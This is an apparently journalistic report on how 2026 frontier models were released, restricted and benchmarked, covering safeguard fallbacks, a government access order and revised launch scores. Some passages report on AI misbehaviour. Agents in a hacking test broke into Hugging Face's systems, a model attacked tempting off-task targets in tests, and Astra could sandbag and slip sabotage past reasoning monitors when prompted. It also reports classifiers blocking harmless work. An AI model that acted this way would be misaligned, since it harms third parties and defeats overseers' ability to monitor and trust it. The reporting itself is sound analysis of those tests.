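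On June 2, Anthropic wrote that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require "highly robust safeguards" that it had "yet to develop". It released Fable 5 seven days later. The timing is awkward for Anthropic's account, but the two can be reconciled because Fable 5 did not solve what Anthropic had called the hard part, which was making safeguards that stop attackers without getting in the way of defenders. Its safeguards also sent some legitimate security work to the weaker model, and Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Anthropic withheld much of the model's hacking skill and released the rest of its abilities to the public.

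But if such a blunt method was good enough in June, Anthropic might have used it earlier. The company said in April that it wanted to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, which would explain some of the wait. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's early finding that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without any fallback, so the company was ready in June to serve a very large model to the public nearly all the time. Outsiders do not know whether it had enough chips to do so in April.

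Danger explains who got access and why a restricted version still exists. Cost and computing capacity may well have affected the date of the public release. Weighing these factors more exactly would require knowing what Mythos Preview cost to run and how many chips Anthropic had free that spring, and the company has published neither figure.

### How the motives work together

A chip shortage also reduces the revenue a lab loses by delaying a model. Suppose a lab's chips would bring in $500 million a month serving a new model and $450 million serving the existing ones. If all the chips are busy, delaying the new model costs the lab $50 million a month. If it had enough spare chips to serve both, the delay would cost it the full $500 million, less the expense of running them. A lab with no spare chips could therefore delay a model out of sincere concern about safety, and might still have released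 it if it had had more chips.

In an October 21 post, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He said the company first had Mythos-class models in February and held back general release until stronger cyber safeguards were ready in June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. Such a sacrifice would be good evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about danger, but how much it gave up depends on how many customers it could have served.

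The delay was also shorter than the four months in that account suggest. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour safety review that the company had never required before. The announcement came six weeks later, but labs normally spend time testing and improving a new model before they sell it. Anthropic had finished training by March 26 at the latest, when the draft leaked, so it held back a finished model for about eleven weeks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*, reports that Amodei guessed in May that other American labs were one to three months behind, so even eleven weeks was a long time by his own estimate.

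Anthropic may also have restricted Mythos Preview to keep rivals from training on its answers, a practice called distillation, but there is little evidence that this was a reason. The restriction could plausibly have helped, because distillation takes a great many answers, and these are much easier to collect from a public API than from a model that only approved partners can use. But Anthropic gave access to Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, even though all three companies develop their own AI models, and relied on the terms of use to limit what they did with it. In June it began selling answers from Fable 5, a model of the same class, to anyone. If distillation had been the main worry, Anthropic would have had good reason to withhold Fable 5 too, because its fallbacks did not affect most subjects.

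Some people thought the affair was good marketing, and Chang raised this with Amodei. A warning that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises the model's abilities whether or not the warning is justified, so the publicity does not help much in deciding whether it was.

### Anthropic's benchmark scores

The system card was Anthropic's first for a model that it did not make generally available. Anthropic tested programming with four versions of SWE-bench and with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers command-line work. It also ran GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and tests of web research and computer use. To test hacking skill, it used Cybench, CyberGym, and a test based on the Firefox browser. Anthropic described the results as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6, its previous best model, and said that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on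 a variety of coding tasks.

Anthropic disclosed more about these scores than Meta had about Behemoth's. It stated that, unless it said otherwise, the results came from the final version of the model with safeguards on. It discussed whether the SWE-bench problems and two sets of image questions had appeared in the model's training data. It also published the blocklist it used to keep the model from looking up answers to Humanity's Last Exam online, and described its harness for one of the SWE-bench tests.

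These details help a reader judge the method, but repeating the tests required access to the model, which the partners had only for cybersecurity work. A bank could use Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in its own systems, but testing it on olympiad problems or science questions would have fallen outside the terms of access. Although about 50 organisations were using the model, readers still had to rely on Anthropic's own reports for most of the published scores.

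In the card, Anthropic tracked the model's progress with its own modified version of ECI, an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the metric's name to make clear that the figures came from this internal version and not from Epoch's public leaderboard. Scores on Anthropic's version are still developer-reported.

After Fable 5's release in June, anyone could test it, and Artificial Analysis did so at a cost of thousands of dollars. Strong results would make it easier to believe that Anthropic had a very strong model in April. They could not confirm any particular score for Mythos Preview, because Fable 5 is a later model and routes some requests to Opus 4.8.

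### What outsiders tested

Before the announcement, Anthropic let several outside groups, including government organisations, test Mythos Preview for four areas of risk: cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That focus made sense for a decision about danger, but it meant that the headline scores in mathematics, science and ordinary programming were still Anthropic's own measurements.

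Andon Labs helped assess whether the model acts as its developers intend, and Eleos AI Research and a clinical psychiatrist examined questions about its possible welfare. Anthropic's first account of the Eleos findings did not match the latest version of the group's report, and the company corrected its account the next day. Readers who see outside findings only in the lab's own document depend on the lab to summarise them accurately, so the tester's own report is a safer source where one exists.

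The most useful outside result comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and has no product to sell. According to Lichtenberg, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed almost as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview at carrying out a complete cyberattack. This result supports Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had serious offensive abilities.

The same result weakens the claim that Mythos was far ahead of other models. That may have been true when Anthropic drafted its announcement in March, but by early May OpenAI had released a model that came close. Anthropic's restriction could therefore keep this level of skill from the public for only a few weeks, unless OpenAI's own safeguards kept it restricted after that. Lee also mentions outside analysis suggesting that the advance was less frightening than Anthropic had made it sound.

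Anthropic never claimed that its lead would last. In May, Amodei put Chinese models "maybe six to 12 months behind", and in June the company expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was six months after the announcement, at the early end of the forecast, though the comparison again came from Anthropic. The restriction's value to defenders depended on how many flaws they could repair in that time.

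### The flaws as evidence

Anthropic based its case for danger more on flaws the model had found in real software than on benchmark scores. These flaws have an advantage as evidence because a program's maintainers can examine them without access to the model. Anthropic's examples included a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw. The maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time of the announcement.

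For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Changing the document changes the hash, so when the company later reveals the details, outsiders can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same document in April. They cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw was serious or how much help the model had in finding it.

The totals are harder to check than the examples. Amodei said in May that Mythos had found almost 300 flaws in Firefox, where an earlier model had found about 20 three months before. In the interview with Chang he gave the exact number as 271, more than 13 times the earlier model's total. This suggests a large improvement, but it is not a controlled comparison like a benchmark. The number of flaws a model finds depends on how long it searches and how much of the program it covers, so a fair test would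 give both models the same budget and the same version of Firefox.

Amodei also spoke of "tens of thousands" of flaws across all software, and said Anthropic had not announced many of them because only a small fraction had been fixed. By June, the company reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and repairing the flaws such models find. These totals may therefore include findings that nobody has yet confirmed, so they deserve less weight than counts of flaws that maintainers have examined and fixed.

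AI Directory criticized Anthropic for not fully sharing the test results behind its warning, which left outside researchers struggling to confirm it. It also cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who told the Financial Times that the warning could have come months earlier or later but that the broader risk from AI-assisted hacking was real. The developer Simon Willison was more sympathetic. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, he wrote that the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was "a reasonable trade-off".

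Both reactions fit the evidence. The repaired flaws and the British test make it hard to dismiss the danger as an invention to cover a chip shortage. They do not show how large the model's advantage was, and Anthropic could not publish the details of unrepaired flaws without helping attackers exploit them.

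## Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: releases limited by safeguards and by the US government

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, was the first Mythos-class model that outsiders could run without an invitation. When a request looked dangerous, Anthropic's system either refused it or sent it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so each tester had to decide how to count those results. Three days after the launch, a US government order led Anthropic to shut the model down for everyone. Two weeks after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only for customers whose names it had given to the government.

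### What happened to a flagged request

Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, but Anthropic added safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and can stop the main model from answering. At launch, they mainly covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by distillation. Anthropic made them broad so that it could launch sooner, and they blocked most requests of any kind in biology and chemistry.

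According to Anthropic's system card for the two models, the next step depended on how the request had arrived. In the company's chat apps, Opus 4.8 answered automatically and the user saw a notice. The API, which most testers use, refused the request by default, but developers could turn on an option to send it to Opus 4.8 instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code, which some testers used as their harness, switched models automatically and recorded the change in a separate log.

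Both arrangements could mislead a careless tester. The API reported a refusal as a successful response, not an error, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* warns developers. Test software that checked only for errors would have recorded an empty answer and marked it wrong. In Claude Code, a tester who did not search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) added a fallback setting to Inspect, its testing software, so that users could choose how to handle refusals.

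According to *Behold Mythos!*, also from The Batch, Fable 5 at first gave degraded answers to requests about building frontier AI models. By June 11, Anthropic had changed this safeguard to send those requests to an Opus model, as the other safeguards did. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI research in its first two days may have measured the degraded answers, and counting fallbacks would not have revealed the problem.

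### How testers counted the answers

Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before launch with fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on, and counted Opus 4.8's answers toward Fable 5's score. The combined score was 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam but only 2% on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of office work. Anthropic had said that fallback would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. The 8% and 5% figures can both be right, because biology questions are more common in benchmarks than in customers' requests.

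The 9% fallback rate limits how much Opus 4.8 could have raised Fable 5's score on Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5 scored 53%, and Opus 4.8 scored about 46% on its own. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the flagged questions as on the rest, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points. Counting refusals as failures would then lower Fable 5's score to about 49% and its lead over Opus 4.8 from 7 points to 3. If Opus 4.8 answered every flagged question correctly, Fable 5 still earned 44% by itself.

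Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, tested Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API refused so many requests, especially in biology and cybersecurity (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It also published what the scores would have been if every refusal were a failure. On its overall index, which mostly covers work such as finance, law and programming, the score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from 2nd place to 94th.

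Based on the two GPQA figures, Opus 4.8 supplied 37.6 of the 93.2 points in the score published under Fable 5's name, or two fifths of the correct answers. Anthropic reported 94.1% on GPQA for Mythos 5, the same model without these classifiers. If Fable 5 was equally accurate on the questions it answered, it answered about 59% of the benchmark and refused the other 41%. On that assumption, Opus 4.8 got about 92% of the refused questions right, so using it in place of Fable 5 on those questions hardly changed the total.

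GPQA is now too easy to separate the two models, but some harder tests do. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks, five times with each model. Mythos 5 scored 88%, Fable 5 with fallback 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable 5 therefore kept less than a third of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8, although only 20.9% of its runs switched models. If those runs had been typical, Fable 5 should have scored about 87%. They may have involved the tasks where a stronger model helps most, or switching models mid-task may have hurt performance. With 89 tasks, chance could also explain part of the shortfall.

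The testers behind Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable results, separated the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone from those in which Opus 4.8 took part. They reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, often partway through. On the untouched tasks it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. It passed 17.6% of the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall, behind GPT-5.5's 24.0%. (These figures cannot all describe the same runs. If Opus 4.8 had taken over 35% of the tasks, the overall rate would be 21.0%.)

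Splitting the tasks gives a cleaner comparison because Fable 5's score on the untouched tasks includes no work by Opus 4.8, and the rivals face the same tasks. Fable 5's 7-point lead over Opus 4.8 on those tasks is good evidence that it was the stronger model at the work it was allowed to do. But the classifiers determined which tasks were left, so the result is weak evidence of Fable 5's ability in biology or security.

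### The retention dispute

The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests. Anthropic had introduced a rule to store all requests to Mythos-class models, and the answers, for 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud. It wanted the records to detect new attacks, including ones spread over many requests, and to find where its classifiers were blocking harmless requests. The company promised not to train on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

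This conflicted with the ARC Prize Foundation's zero-retention rule. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, which addressed the most obvious danger, but the foundation would have had to trust Anthropic to keep that promise. Some other testers also withheld their private questions from the model.

The gap has since partly closed. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on ARC-AGI-3. The entry uses the model's release date, so it does not show how long the foundation had to wait. Since the foundation still requires zero retention, Anthropic probably agreed to an exception. Fable 5.1 also has no ARC-AGI-3 score, but Fable 5.2 has scores on all three tests.

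### Which score answers which question

Buyers, unlike researchers, want to know what Anthropic's service will return. The blended score shows this for people who use the chat apps or turn on fallback in the API, and the score that counts refusals as failures shows it for developers who leave the API at its default. Neither score is much use to customers whose work differs from the benchmark. A law firm might go months without a fallback, while a virologist's requests would have gone to Opus 4.8 nearly every time.

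Results from Mythos 5, or from tasks that Fable 5 finished alone, best show what the model itself can do. Almost all of the Mythos 5 scores came from Anthropic, which chose whether to test Mythos 5 or Fable 5 on each benchmark and labelled the results by model. For ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program without seeing its source code, Anthropic published only a Mythos 5 score because Fable 5's classifiers block the central task. The best scores from each test, taken together, do not describe a model that ordinary customers could use.

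A few outside results exist for Mythos 5, all of which required Anthropic's permission. Artificial Analysis ran the physics benchmark CritPt on it and recorded 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for GPT-5.5 and 20.9% for Opus 4.8. The UK's AI Security Institute tested its hacking skills, and METR assessed its ability to do AI research.

Fable 5's classifiers seldom interfere with ordinary programming, so its results there are a fairly good guide to the model's ability. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured Fable 5 at 72.9% on its own benchmark, against 64.3% for GPT-5.5. That lead is harder to attribute to the choice of scoring rule than any of Fable 5's scores on science questions.

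### Scores that change while the weights stay the same

Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so a tester who reruns a benchmark may get a different score from the same weights. On August 7 the company retrained its biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Fable 5 could now help with lab results and everyday medical questions, but it still sent requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the fallback model, which had also changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Vals AI's GPQA score of 55.56% was therefore probably out of date two months after the test, even though Fable 5 itself had not changed.

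Testers continued to disagree about method when Fable 5.1 came out in September. Artificial Analysis again published a blended score, and noted that the fallback models had written about 4% of the output. That figure cannot show whether fallback had become rarer since June, when the company counted tasks and not tokens. Vals AI again published both kinds of score, this time counting any task in which a fallback model took part as a failure:

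| Benchmark | With fallback | Fallback counted as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.67% | 5.83% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

SRE Bench, named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running, had by far the largest gap. A fallback model took part in 195 of its 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 23% (60 tasks passed) when passes involving the fallback model counted, and 11% (28 tasks) when they did not. Those 28 passes were 42% of the 67 tasks it handled alone. Of the three scores, only the 42% describes Fable 5.1 working without help, but it covers about a quarter of the benchmark, and those tasks may have been the easier ones.

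Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1 still blocked some harmless work, though less than Fable 5 had at launch. Amazon, which sells access to the model, tells customers to expect materially higher refusal rates than with earlier Claude models. LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, found that on most of its tests, more than half of the refusals came after Fable 5.1 had begun its analysis. The model had typically run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens before it refused. A tester without a fallback model pays for that work and gets no answer.

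According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API now names the model that answered and usually gives the category of any refusal, which makes it easier to tell the models apart. In a long test, however, once a conversation falls back, the system can send its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour without trying Fable 5 first. If the fallback model is overloaded, the tester gets a refusal instead, so a blended score can depend on how busy Anthropic's servers were.

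### The June 12 directive

On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order relied on export controls, the rules that limit the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the ban extended to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in a note to clients titled *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

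Anthropic disabled both models worldwide that evening and said the scope of the order left it no choice. To serve only Americans, it would have had to know every user's nationality, including that of people who reached the models through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig points out that the problem also affects internal tools and automated agents that send requests to the models without anyone logging in to Anthropic's service.

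The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic, officials said they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might give foreign adversaries the hacking skills the safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic replied that the method worked only in a narrow case and that people could get similar help from other public models, including GPT-5.5, which the government had not restricted. It argued that a general standard of recalling widely used products over such flaws would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by every frontier lab. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

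Outsiders had little basis for judging this dispute because they could not see the government's evidence or use the model. Anthropic's launch post gave some support to each side. According to the post, bug bounty participants had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. A general method would have been a much stronger reason for a recall than the narrow method Anthropic described.

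Politics may also have played a part. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Kahn also cites the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had invited the order by marketing its product as a weapon.

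In the last full week of June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide by the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures, so that companies and officials would have an agreed way to decide which failures warrant a recall.

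For more than two weeks, independent testers could not run Fable 5. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI had published their scores on launch day, but nobody could repeat the tests, try another harness or start a new benchmark. Even a tester who began on June 9 had only about three and a half days before the model went offline. Outsiders could still study Opus 4.8, the fallback model, because it remained on sale.

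The relaunch may have changed what they were measuring. The newsletter AInauten describes stricter safeguards after the pause and repeats a report by the website Geeky Gadgets that scores had fallen about 10 points since June. This is weak evidence, because the figure is second-hand and the test behind it is unclear. But the reported drop was largest on tasks that involve monitoring software, which resemble the work that caused so many fallbacks on SRE Bench in September.

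The shutdown also interrupted a launch that Anthropic had already limited for lack of capacity. The company had planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions until June 22, then charge for it separately until there was enough capacity to serve everyone. This suggests that chips were scarce in June, which makes it more plausible that they were also scarce in April, when Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview.

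### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. The series had three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials were worried about models that can find software flaws, which foreign militaries and intelligence services could exploit.

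OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and said it involved sharing customers' names with the government and receiving feedback. But in a memo to staff obtained by The Information, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If the government can reject customers, they need its permission to use the model, even if OpenAI calls the arrangement voluntary.

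The government had few rules to apply. On June 2, Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a system in which labs could volunteer new models for review up to 30 days before release, but the agencies had not yet built it. OpenAI said it had agreed to the limited preview because it was the quickest route to a wide release, but objected to making such a process the "long-term default". It complained that this "keeps the best tools" from the people who need them (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Critics also noted that the government had published no criteria and gave rejected companies no way to appeal.

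OpenAI's own safety rules did not require it to withhold Sol. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, and OpenAI concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. However, OpenAI had also planned to have people spend two more weeks trying to defeat the safeguards before the full launch, so the request may have delayed the release by less than the thirteen days between the preview and general availability.

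The White House cleared the models after technical tests and talks with OpenAI, and the company released them to everyone on July 9. Until then, only testers with access from OpenAI or one of the approved partners could check claims such as Sol's improvement in programming. OpenAI also described Sol as "competitive with" Mythos on an important hacking benchmark, but in late June an ordinary tester could run neither model. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, and after July 9 anyone with an account could run Sol on other tests. Mythos 5 remained available only to the partners Anthropic had approved.

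## OpenAI's Astra models: a paused project, changing launch scores and a cancelled release

The government had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. In August 2026, a month after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, OpenAI itself chose to slow work on its next model, Astra. It launched the first version, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3 and changed several of the published scores within hours. On September 28 it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had done worse than its predecessor in tests of its behaviour.

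### The August pause

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down. The first was an accident in July, when AI agents it was running through a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI halted work in which its models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks it attempts.) The pause interrupted some of Astra's training.

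The second reason was Astra's own skill at hacking. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High".

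OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. By August 18, some training and testing met the rules, but a significant number of jobs were still on hold. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed paused until August 28. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the longest delay affected those versions rather than the model OpenAI released in September.

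Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards, but weakened that promise in February. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against superhuman AI, argued in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that one company's temporary pause was not enough and that governments should step in.

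Outsiders cannot work out how long the pause delayed the launch. The launch came 27 days after the August 7 announcement, but OpenAI had not published a release date beforehand and would have spent some of those days on testing anyway.

The new safeguards also made the model more expensive to run. OpenAI had long monitored its riskiest internal work, and it now extended automated monitoring of reasoning and actions to all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. Staff were on call to stop suspicious work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models, and it kept a similar system for customers after the launch. If the overhead were the same for customers, a model that cost $13 per million tokens to serve would cost about $16. A lab that withholds a model until it has good safeguards may therefore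 also be waiting until it can afford to run them.

### What allowed the launch

Two days before the launch, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. In tests led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

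OpenAI nonetheless judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for a release. It had trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. In a test using requests designed to get around this training, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters provided a further safeguard against the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI also initially limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers.

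The other danger was that Astra might attack something on its own, as the agents had in July. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets that a model could break into instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. (Two days later, OpenAI reported 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test.) OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

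The monitors had a known weakness. They rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra had more control over that reasoning than Sol and was less likely to reveal wrongdoing in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI said that these findings came largely from such tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol overall to break security and safety restrictions. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

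Customers could not check the hacking results that had led to the pause, because OpenAI had obtained them with its usual safeguards off and the version it sold refused even to write a demonstration attack for a known flaw. During one benchmark, Astra had found two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. The maintainers could confirm these two flaws without using the model, as with the flaws Mythos Preview found.

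### Scores that changed on launch day

OpenAI's launch post went online shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, disappeared, and was widely visible again about two hours later. Forlini's (2026) Fortune report, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared copies of the page that a web archive had saved at different times. The table lists the main changes.

| Score | September 3, 2:23 p.m. | September 3, about 5:20 p.m. | September 4, evening |
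|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own ExploitBench test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI first told Fortune that the post had disappeared because of a software bug, then blamed an internet outage. It later said that it could not disclose the reason, but that it was unrelated to the scores. It described the score changes as fixes meant to give the best estimate of how the available models perform, and said most tests vary by "a few percentage points" depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run.

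The hallucination rate appears to measure how often a model makes false claims about its own abilities. A fall from 4.2% to 2% is within "a few percentage points", but it halves the error rate. Chance could easily explain the fall if the test had 200 questions, where it would mean about four fewer errors, but not if it had 5,000, where it would mean 110 fewer. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained to Fortune that the system card left out the number of questions and gave "barely any details about the evaluation". Sol's rate fell by a similar amount at the same time, which suggests that OpenAI changed something about the test or its grading rather than simply rerunning Astra until it did better.

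The FrontierMath scores are easier to interpret because they are all consistent with a set of 41 problems. On that assumption, Astra solved 40, while Fable 5.1's score went from 36 to 32 and then to 34. After Fortune's report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed it as 36 again. Astra's lead over Fable, its main rival, was therefore four problems in the first and last versions, but eight in the version online when most readers could first see the page.

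The ExploitBench change made Astra look less impressive because it roughly doubled the score of the older model, Sol, from 5.5% to 11.5%. The test uses 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI told Fortune that the 11.5% came from a reasoning-effort level that customers could not buy, and that it might restore the 5.5%. It did, but in a footnote added to a later copy of *GPT-6 Astra*, it called the 5.5% "an artifact" of a limit of 300 turns per attempt, which customers at the highest setting would not face. These explanations, that 11.5% is too high for the product and that 5.5% is too low, can both be right if the true figure lies between the two. Astra scored 39%, which is about seven times the lower figure and a little over three times the higher one.

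Reuel and Hardy also raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get the highest score. OpenAI disclosed one form of this in a note on the launch page, which says that each score is the highest at any effort level. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's newest benchmark, and the published page gave 99.9%. Those are the foundation's results for Astra at maximum and high effort respectively, so the published score is the best of six settings. The gain was only about a point, but taking the best of six could add several points on a test where scores vary more between runs.

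Some changes favoured Anthropic, whose Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the checkpoint, harness and grading are still changing. He wanted companies to state what they had changed whenever they revised a score. OpenAI does this in the change log of its system card. One entry, dated September 22, corrects Astra's results on the HealthBench tests because OpenAI had run them with the wrong settings. Readers had to rely on archived copies of the launch page to see what had changed there.

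The revisions are poor evidence that OpenAI was rigging its results, since it soon reversed most of those that had helped Astra. It also published results on which Astra lost to Fable 5.1, by 61.2 to 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam. But anyone who copied the table on the first evening copied down a lead in mathematics twice as large as the one OpenAI later settled on.

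### Two verified scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and finish each level in few moves. The score compares the player's move count with that of people who had never seen the game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median for each level as its human baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in the standard harness and 99.9% in the "Provider Adapter" harness. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the system condenses the history when it grows too long (compaction).

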